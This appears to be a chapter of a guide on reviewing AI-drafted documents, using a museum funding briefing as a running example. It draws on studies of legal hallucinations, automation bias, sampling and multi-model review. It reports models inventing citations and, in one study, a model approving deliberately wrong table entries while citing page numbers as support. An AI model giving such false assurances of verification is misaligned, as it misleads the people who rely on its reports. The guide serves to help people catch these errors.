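Many assistants now use *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. This reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. The best-known measurements come from a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024. The tools did better than GPT-4, but LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave misleading or false information in over one in six responses, and Westlaw's tool did so in one in three.

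This range, often given as 17% to 33%, is the share of responses that contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, not the share that invented cases. The same beSpacific article notes that the products have changed since the study, but also that in April 2026 a court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. Vendors' assurances are not much help, since Charlotin compared their marketing over time and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

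In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than early GPT-4o models, which had improved on earlier ones. Stronger models and assistants that search as they write may do better.

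A rate of 6.57% per citation adds up over a whole document. If each of the briefing's 12 citations had that chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invented citation would be

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹² ≈ 56%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can do the checking. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real legal briefs, most of them written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. GPT-5 searched legal databases and the web before judging each excerpt.

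| Planted error | Share caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall, it caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than it did without searching. It also found more than ten real mistakes by the original lawyers, including a quotation from the law with "over" in place of "of". It did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. The museum would have a similar problem with books and paywalled articles, since a checker can't compare a quotation with a text it can't open.

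These figures suggest that an automatic checker is a good first filter for checking whether sources exist. It is less reliable for quotations, because at that rate it would miss about one false quotation in six. The figures also don't show how often the checker raised false alarms. Charlotin, who has developed his own checker, told AFP that he can't guarantee it won't make mistakes.

### Who is responsible

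Courts and professional bodies generally agree that the person who submits the work is responsible for it. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's research. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist.

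Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer can't leave professional judgment to the tool. American judges have shown little flexibility about citations in court filings. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former government lawyer had submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. The court held him responsible for the authorities he presented, regardless of how they got into the brief.

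Someone who signs a document is responsible for it, even if a colleague used the AI. In June 2026, AFP reported that a federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over briefs that cited non-existent cases. She warned local lawyers against acting as a "rubberstamp" for other people's work. Judges have had the same problem with their staff. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi court order that a law clerk drafted with AI. The order contained a non-existent ruling and statements from people who didn't exist. The judge called the errors clerical, but the appeals court gave the case to another judge.

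Admitting an error promptly helps. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-written brief and gave her lack of openness about it as one of its reasons.

The same principle applies to the museum's staff member, who doesn't have to satisfy a court. If a trustee asks where a figure came from, it isn't enough to reply that the assistant said it had checked.

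### Working through the briefing

The table shows all four checks applied to the briefing. The errors are invented, and the times are rough estimates for sources available online.

| Check | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 12 citations | 2 for the 11 found, 10 for the missing one | 32 | The article by Harding and Osei doesn't exist |
| Quotation | 5 quotations | 3 | 15 | One has a wrong word, and another isn't in its source |
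| Support | 11 citations | 6 | 66 | One source is about a main site |
| Currency | 10 citations | 2 | 20 | The cost guide has a newer edition |

The checks take 133 minutes, and nine of the 12 citations and three of the five quotations pass. An invented source takes longer to check than a real one because the staff member has to look in several places before giving up. Searching a library catalogue and the journal's table of contents is usually enough.

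To check a quotation, the staff member opens the source and searches for four or five unusual words from the middle of the quotation. If the search finds them, the staff member still needs to compare the rest word by word. If it finds nothing, searching for fewer words may find a version with one word changed, as in the Louisiana brief. Scanned documents often can't be searched, so checking them takes longer. If the quotation leaves words out, the staff member should read the missing words in the source.

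The support check takes the most time because it requires reading. The staff member needs to know what a figure counts, where and in which year, and that information is often in a table heading or the paragraph before. A model can help once it has the text:

> Below are a claim and the pages it cites. Quote the sentence that supports the claim, or say that none does. Then list anything in the claim that isn't in these pages.

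The staff member should then search the source for that sentence, in case the model has invented it.

To check whether a source is current, it is usually enough to look for a later edition, a correction or a newer year of the same statistics. Academic articles can also be retracted, in which case the journal normally posts a notice at the top of the article's page.

Each failure needs a different repair. The staff member can correct the misquoted word in one quotation from its source, and replace the other quotation with a paraphrase of what its source says. They can narrow the claim about second sites to match the evidence. They can also take the new price from the current cost guide and redo any sum that used the old price.

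The missing article is harder to deal with. Suppose the briefing cited it for the claim that a second site usually takes a fifth of its visitors from the first. That claim might be true, but the briefing no longer has any evidence for it. Asking the model to "fix the reference" would repeat the Louisiana lawyer's mistake. If the model suggests another article, that is a new citation and needs all four checks. If the staff member can't find a real source, they have to remove the claim.

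People tend to skip these checks when they are short of time. A lawyer who filed "phantom" quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude blamed "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). With only an hour, the staff member could spend 47 minutes checking that all 12 sources exist and comparing all five quotations. The remaining time is enough to read two sources properly, which should be the two that matter most to the vote on the £1.4 million.

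## How well people catch the errors that remain

After correcting the sources, the museum's staff member gives the briefing to the finance officer for a last read. Suppose two errors remain. Page 5 lists six front-of-house staff for the new site, but a rota for the planned hours needs eight. The running costs on page 8 leave out insurance for the empty building before it opens. The finance officer knows enough to catch both errors but could miss them in ten tidy pages where nearly everything is right.

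*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Even people who know that machines make mistakes can have it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time. These answers don't show whether the checks found any mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error.

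### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated every task they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest work and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it. Operators who no longer run the plant lose the skill of running it, but they still have to take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She also cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

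She argues that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then gives a person the "impossible task" of judging whether the computer is doing the job well.

Some of this doesn't apply to a briefing, because a document doesn't change while the finance officer rereads page 5, looks up the rota or leaves the rest until tomorrow. The point about practice applies more closely. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a process by hand notice odd readings because they are using them. A finance officer can read a finished staffing section without working through the rota, but one who wrote the section would have had to work through it, and would probably have arrived at the number eight without setting out to check anything.

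### Experiments with wrong advice

Bainbridge offered an argument with few measurements, but researchers have since tested how people respond to bad advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could optionally consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. They meant the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

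*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions were altered to include errors in some cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered suggestions, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with altered suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

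The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Correct advice presumably raised the first group's scores, so the gap between the groups probably overstates the harm to the second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it.

Experience helps people catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

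| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, so experts can be misled without persuasive prose. The AI product was simulated, and these figures aren't a forecast for any real one.

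In a 2023 experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that suited the AI of the time and one chosen to be beyond its abilities. Consultants who used AI got that one right less often than those who didn't. A newer model may do the same task easily, but users still can't tell from a polished answer whether a task was beyond the abilities of the model that wrote it.

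### When a person and a model work together

A person can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 participants. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On its own, the model scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

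Some researchers have blamed poor prompting. The physicians may also have overruled correct suggestions, the opposite of automation bias. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result with members of the public. People who had a model's help identified medical conditions less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources.

Whether a person does better with a model depends on how often it is right and what the person does when it is wrong. If *r* is the share of suggestions that are right, *a* the person's accuracy when they are right and *b* their accuracy when they are wrong, then

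accuracy with the model = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Someone who would score *h* alone gains from the model only if

*r* > (*h* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a very experienced radiologist would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without suggestions. Given the figures in the table, the suggestions would help only if more than 80% of them were right. In the last 40 cases of the experiment, 70% of the suggestions were right, so this radiologist would have done better alone.

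Other pairings of expert and model work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a medical model called AMIE and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and combining cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

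*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Together with the mammogram results, this suggests that the people who gain most from a model are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. At the museum, a new employee might learn a lot from a model's draft of the running costs but not notice that it leaves out insurance.

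### What makes an error hard to see

A muddled paragraph in a person's draft often shows where the writer was unsure. A model's prose usually lacks this clue because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, invented answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones.

Rare errors are also harder to catch, because a reader who keeps finding nothing has less reason to keep looking. The finance officer, for example, will read four good pages before reaching the wrong staff number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams using an AI tool with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The study measured use of the tool, not error detection, but the result is consistent with Bainbridge's view that people stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably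 for a long time.

Some errors, such as the Louisiana brief's misrepresentation of real rulings, are visible only to someone who knows the subject or opens the source. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender says legal AI tools often make this kind of error. The extra reading needed to catch such errors can discourage people from checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers said lack of time limited how critically they could think.

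Reading the model's version first can also change the question the reader asks. When the finance officer sees "six staff", they are likely to ask whether six is plausible, and it is. If they had started from the opening hours, they would have asked how many people the site needs. The missing insurance is even harder to notice, because nothing on page 8 looks wrong. In Song's tests, a model's review of its own work was also poor at catching omissions, so the finance officer can't assume that an earlier check by the model caught them.

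### Work passed to colleagues

If the sender doesn't check a document, the recipient has to. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

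These two costs don't match if $186 applies to every employee, because

$186 × 12 × 10,000 ≈ $22.3 million.

Multiplying by the 40% of employees who received workslop gives about $8.9 million, so the $186 is evidently the monthly cost per affected employee. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

The estimate is also based entirely on self-reports. The researchers calculated the cost from the time respondents said they had spent and the salaries they gave (Fortune, 2025). Recipients often can't know whether a colleague used AI, and they may be more likely to suspect it when a document is bad. People also wrote empty memos before AI, so the survey can't show how much of the two hours is new. BetterUp sells a service that it presents as a remedy. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, treats the survey as another case of eye-catching numbers from weak methods.

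The complaint itself is still credible. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One objected to colleagues who send AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Some said such incidents made them warier of anything the same person sent later. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, who were on the original team, blame management more than the technology in their follow-up, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026).

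The staff member took 133 minutes to check the briefing's sources. If nine trustees each repeated those checks, they would spend about 20 hours in total, but more likely each would assume that somebody else had done them.

### What helps people find errors

A general warning is the easiest measure to add, but it has the weakest evidence that it works. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. A note on the museum's briefing saying it was written with AI would be honest, but it probably wouldn't help anyone notice the missing insurance.

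More specific information looks more promising. In another experiment in the review, people caught more errors across three kinds of task when they were told where the AI tended to fail. Citing sources also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reached a more favourable conclusion, that physicians found it easier to identify and correct a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. Physicians may be able to check each step against the case, whereas a lay reader might know only that the explanation sounds sensible. An explanation of the staffing figure that shows the rota is much more useful to a finance officer than one that says six is typical of small museums.

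Experience of errors might make people check more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey doesn't show which came first.

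#### Marking doubtful passages

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to direct doctors' attention. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

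The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also gave them the verdict of three more models, so they may have followed the light without examining the case any more closely. Following it would still have improved their scores in the trial, but would fail whenever the other models were wrong too.

The museum could copy the idea by asking a different model to mark claims that may be wrong. Readers may then pay less attention to the unmarked text, including any errors that both models make.

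#### Forming a view first

If reading the model's answer first is part of the problem, making people think before they accept it might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft for each of five tasks, and three of the drafts contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group was given no questions.

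People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who considered changes accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but none of the three groups, including the one that did both, differed significantly from the control group. Participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, so their opinions did not match which questions worked better.

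According to the abstract, looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, appears to contradict this. In that analysis, people in the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft accurately. But the analysis reverses the original ranking of all four groups and the finding that people did worse on drafts with errors, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the adjusted result would favour looking for assumptions. The published results don't establish whether the questions work better than no questions.

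Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompting people to think about why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did. The most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating.

The writing experiment didn't test forming a view before seeing any of the model's work, because participants had already seen the AI's plan when they answered. The finance officer can do this in ten minutes by writing down, before opening the briefing, how many staff the opening hours require and which running costs they expect. They then compare their notes with pages 5 and 8. This is one of the few ways to catch an omission, because their list will include insurance, which is missing from the briefing.

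#### Checklists, time and practice

Aviation and medicine use checklists to make people stop and think, but Bainbridge's remark about logs suggests that people can complete a checklist without thinking, for example by ticking "staffing checked" without looking at the rota. An item such as "Staff needed on a Saturday, from the rota: ___" is harder to complete without doing the check.

Reviewers also need enough time, but time alone won't make them careful. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from people watching displays, so it may not apply exactly to reading. It still supports having the finance officer read the pages about money in one short session, while alert, and the rest in another.

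Planted errors can test both human and model review, and they give the human reviewer something to find. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in a computer that was deliberately made to fail more often. The museum should therefore tell reviewers that some copies contain planted errors, and remove the errors afterwards.

She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift to keep their skills. At the museum, the finance officer might build one staffing budget a year from the rota, without a model's draft.

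## Dividing the review between user and assistant

The assistant, the staff member, the finance officer, a colleague from the front desk and a spreadsheet, among others, could each review the museum's briefing. Each will miss some kinds of error, so the staff member has to decide who checks what, and three questions help with that decision.

Is the evidence in the draft, or does somebody have to look elsewhere?

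Is the standard explicit, like a page limit, or does it depend on the readers?

What does a missed error cost? The answer determines how much checking the document deserves and whether a sample of its claims is enough.

The user can sometimes change the answers to the first two questions. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations and found black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. They then told the model to check its work rigorously, convert its files to images and inspect the layout. The squares disappeared because the model now had the evidence and instructions on what to look for. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, so someone still had to check the slides.

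### Who checks what

| Defect | Who looks first | Who decides | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Spell-checker, then assistant | Assistant, except in names and quotations | A dictionary or the house style |
| Contradictions | Assistant, in a new conversation | User | Both passages and the original record |
| Arithmetic | Spreadsheet | User, who confirms the inputs | A fresh calculation |
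| Missed instructions | Assistant, with the original request | User | The request, point by point |
| False sources | Assistant with search, or user | User | The opened source |
| Altered meaning | Diff and protected-item list | Whoever knows the evidence | The saved original |
| Worse prose | A reader comparing versions blind | User | The fault the rewrite was meant to fix |
| Unsupported estimates | Assistant, giving bounds first | User | Checked inputs and a spreadsheet |
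| Omissions | A person with a list made before reading | Someone who knows the subject | The list, the rota or last year's budget |
| Unsuitability for the reader | Someone like the reader | User | What that person thinks the text asks for |

The assistant can often find a defect that it can't resolve. For example, it can point out that the briefing gives attendance as both 96,000 and 90,000, but only the museum's records show which is right.

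The rows are narrow because checking "quality" involves several jobs that rely on different evidence. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the review of a research paper into ten aspects for the same reason, then directs human effort to those where the model is least certain. The museum should instead divide the checks according to where the evidence is, because a model's certainty is an unreliable guide to its errors.

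### Software as a third reviewer

Spreadsheets, diffs and search commands apply the same rule every time. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that a model given a single general review prompt found 11 of 27 planted defects. Some of the defects it missed were in the reference file or the analysis code and left no sign in the prose. Others broke conventions that a general reviewer wouldn't treat as errors, such as a limit on dashes. Fixed rules can catch both kinds if someone has written a rule for each.

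The staff member should run the spreadsheet and read the output, even when the model has a calculator. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with model judges that had the same evidence. The judges detected fewer planted faults than the checker, which was nine to ten times faster. Giving the judges a calculator didn't raise their detection rate, partly because they rarely used its result.

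A rule can also be too loose. When the checker in that study allowed a difference of one unit in the last displayed digit, it missed 12 of 18 errors of exactly that size. If the museum's spreadsheet ignores differences of up to £0.1 million as rounding, it will also ignore a £0.1 million mistake.

### What the assistant hands over

The assistant should return the document with a short note. The note lists the changes it made, the claims it didn't verify and how it derived each estimate. It uses the word "verified" only where it names the check. For the museum, it might read:

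> I corrected 14 spelling and punctuation errors. On page 3, I changed last year's attendance from 96,000 to 90,000, the total of the monthly figures. The ropeworks' closing date (1962) and the other museum's 60,000 visitors come from memory and are unverified. I couldn't find the article by Harding and Osei. I estimate 30,000 to 90,000 visits a year, based on 600,000 people within an hour and 5 to 15 visits for every 100 people, but I haven't checked either rate against other museums. The £1.4 million repair cost matches page 4 of the surveyor's report, which I opened. I checked no other sources. The running costs may be incomplete because I had no list of expected costs.

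The rule about "verified" matters because a model can approve entries that are plainly wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts taken from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model passed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also passed 40 cells whose entries the researchers had swapped with others, and cited page numbers in support. A page number is therefore not evidence that an entry is correct until someone checks the page, but it makes that check quick.

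The line for doubtful points lets the assistant report a problem it noticed but didn't resolve. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that keeps a log as it reads a paper. Some errors appeared in the log but not in the final review.

The staff member checks the note against a diff and any activity log, then adds who checked each item, how long it took and what changed. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, recommends naming the checker and recording these details so that a decline in checking becomes visible. If the time spent checking sources at the museum fell from 133 minutes to 20 over three briefings, it would be worth asking why.

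### What the user supplies

The user has to tell the assistant what the document is for and who will read it, and give it the sources. Most of this belongs in the original request:

> This briefing is for nine trustees who will vote on spending our £1.4 million building reserve. They have ten minutes to read it, and two of them doubt that the neighbourhood wants a second site. Use the attached attendance records, survey and surveyor's report. Mark any claim that comes from anywhere else.

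Even when a request is precise, much of the output still needs checking. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparisons with human work, experts rejected the work of Claude, Gemini and Grok models most often for failing to follow instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest such failures and lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers also report that performance fell when they gave a model less context.

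The user keeps the final judgement because part of the standard is usually unwritten. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, which asked for a legal judgment. When models marked the answers, the results often differed from the official examining committee's marks. Newer models might pass, but the museum's staff member would still have to answer for the briefing at the meeting.

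### The museum's plan

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones require recalculation, outside sources or an expert. It therefore makes sense to start with the quick checks, because a draft may fail them and be sent back before anyone spends two hours on its citations. The times below are invented, except for the 133 minutes calculated earlier for the sources.

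1. Before opening the draft, the finance officer lists the staff and running costs the new site should need (10 minutes).
2. The staff member rebuilds the totals and the visitor estimate in a spreadsheet (30 minutes).
3. In a new conversation, the assistant lists contradictions and missed instructions, and the staff member decides which are real (15 minutes).
4. The staff member puts the 12 citations and 5 quotations through the four source checks (133 minutes), then compares the other 23 claims with the museum's records (46 minutes).
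5. The finance officer compares the list from step 1 with pages 5 and 8 (20 minutes).
6. The assistant corrects the language, and the staff member runs a diff to confirm that every number, name and reference survived (20 minutes).
7. Someone from the front desk reads the first page and says what the board has to decide. The staff member then signs off the briefing (15 minutes).

The language edit comes late because a failed source often means rewriting a sentence, which would waste any earlier polishing. The whole plan takes 289 minutes, nearly five hours.

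### Checking only some of the claims

Step 4 takes the most time, so the staff member may want to check 20 of the 40 claims and trust the rest. Suppose 2 of the 40 are wrong, the staff member picks 20 at random, and every check gives the right answer. The chance that both errors are among the unchecked claims is

(20 ÷ 40) × (19 ÷ 39) ≈ 24%.

| Claims checked | Both errors escape | At least one error escapes |
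|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 94% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% |
| 30 | 6% | 44% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

Checking a random sample of claims is much more useful for estimating how many errors a draft has than for removing them. If 4 of a draft's 40 claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all 4 only about 5% of the time, so a sample with no errors is decent evidence against 4 errors in the draft but weak evidence against 2.

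Sampling is more useful if the staff member checks the other 20 claims whenever the sample contains an error. When the draft has 2 errors, this reduces the chance that the briefing goes out with an error from 76% to 24%. It requires about 35 checks on average, only five fewer than checking every claim. When the draft has no errors, it saves 20 checks.

The board won't give all 40 claims the same weight. The staff member should check every claim that could change the vote and randomly sample the others.

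### Adding another reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 40% remain.

Two different models make errors that are only partly independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

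Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviewers on the 150 planted errors from his earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the texts, found 37.3% of the errors in one fresh-session review, and GPT-5.4 found 42.7% in another. Together they found 56.7%. The combined total would have been about 64% if the two models' misses were unrelated, and 42.7% if GPT-5.4 had caught everything Claude did.

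Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7%, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, so the second model clearly helped. This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The 56.7% was also the best result among several pairings of the same reviews, the lowest of which found 44.7%.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. In an example from *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one ended up with 51 more correct answers than the other.

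Adding more models eventually stops helping. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and listed results for 11 AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all 11 together found 93. If their misses had been unrelated, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

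Agreement between models is also weak support for an estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models they tested on the same question. At that correlation, two models' visitor estimates provide about as much information as 1.3 independent estimates.

The museum will gain most from a second reviewer who has different evidence. The finance officer has a rota and the staff member has the sources, while a second model has the same ten pages as the first. If the museum uses a second model, its severity labels won't help much in deciding which findings to check first. In Song's tests, reviewer models from other developers marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they also marked 55% of their false alarms that way.

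### A low-stakes and a high-stakes document

The same arithmetic leads to different plans when errors take different amounts of time to fix. Suppose the museum also has a background note for a staff planning day, again with 2 wrong claims out of 40. An error in the note takes about 10 minutes to fix, because somebody has to send a correction. An error in the board's briefing takes at least 600 minutes, because the staff member has to redo the paper and the trustees have to meet again.

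The claim checks in step 4 take 179 minutes for 40 claims, or about 4.5 minutes each. If a check always finds the error, it pays when

share of claims wrong × cost of a missed error > time to check.

With 5% of claims wrong, the break-even cost is 4.5 ÷ 0.05 = 90 minutes.

| | Planning-day note | Board briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one missed error | 10 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Average saving from checking 20 claims (takes 90 minutes) | 10 minutes | 600 minutes |
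| Average saving from a second reviewer with unrelated misses | 5 minutes | 288 minutes |
| Average saving from a second reviewer with identical blind spots | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

The second-reviewer rows assume that each reviewer catches 60% of errors. The first reviewer misses 0.8 of the 2 errors on average, and the second reduces that to 0.32 if its misses are unrelated to the first's.

For the planning-day note, the staff member can run a spell-check, ask the assistant for one list of contradictions, and look up the date and the room. For the briefing, it makes sense to check all 40 claims. Relying on two readers instead would be risky. Even if they missed errors independently, both would miss at least one of the 2 errors 29% of the time. If they always missed the same errors, this would happen 64% of the time.

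*Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for the delay that reviewing a draft causes to other work. In its model, a reviewer checks a draft only if the risk of error is above a threshold. That threshold is lower when missed errors do more harm and higher when the reviewer has less time. An overloaded finance officer would therefore let more drafts through unchecked. The museum can avoid this by deciding beforehand which documents get the full review, however busy the week is.

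### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The 60% in these examples is invented, and published detection rates were measured on other people's documents. The museum can get its own figure from a seeded-error test. The staff member copies an old briefing that people have checked thoroughly, plants ten errors in the copy, keeps a list of them, and asks the assistant for its usual review.

The planted errors should cover the kinds that matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives useful patterns, such as changing a number in the introduction but not in the table, strengthening a claim beyond its evidence, or reversing a trend. A museum might change "about as many visitors as last year" to "more visitors than ever". Some errors should be deletions, such as a missing insurance cost. Litvak's first test was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and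 he needed deletions to make it hard enough.

Suppose the assistant finds 7 of the 10. The exact 95% binomial interval for its true detection rate is about 35% to 93%. At a true rate of 35%, it would find 7 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 93% it would find 7 or fewer about as rarely. Even if it found all 10, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%.

The interval matters if the museum uses the result to estimate what remains. Suppose the staff member planted the errors in a copy of the current briefing, and the same review also found 4 real errors. At a detection rate of 70%, the briefing had

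4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7 real errors,

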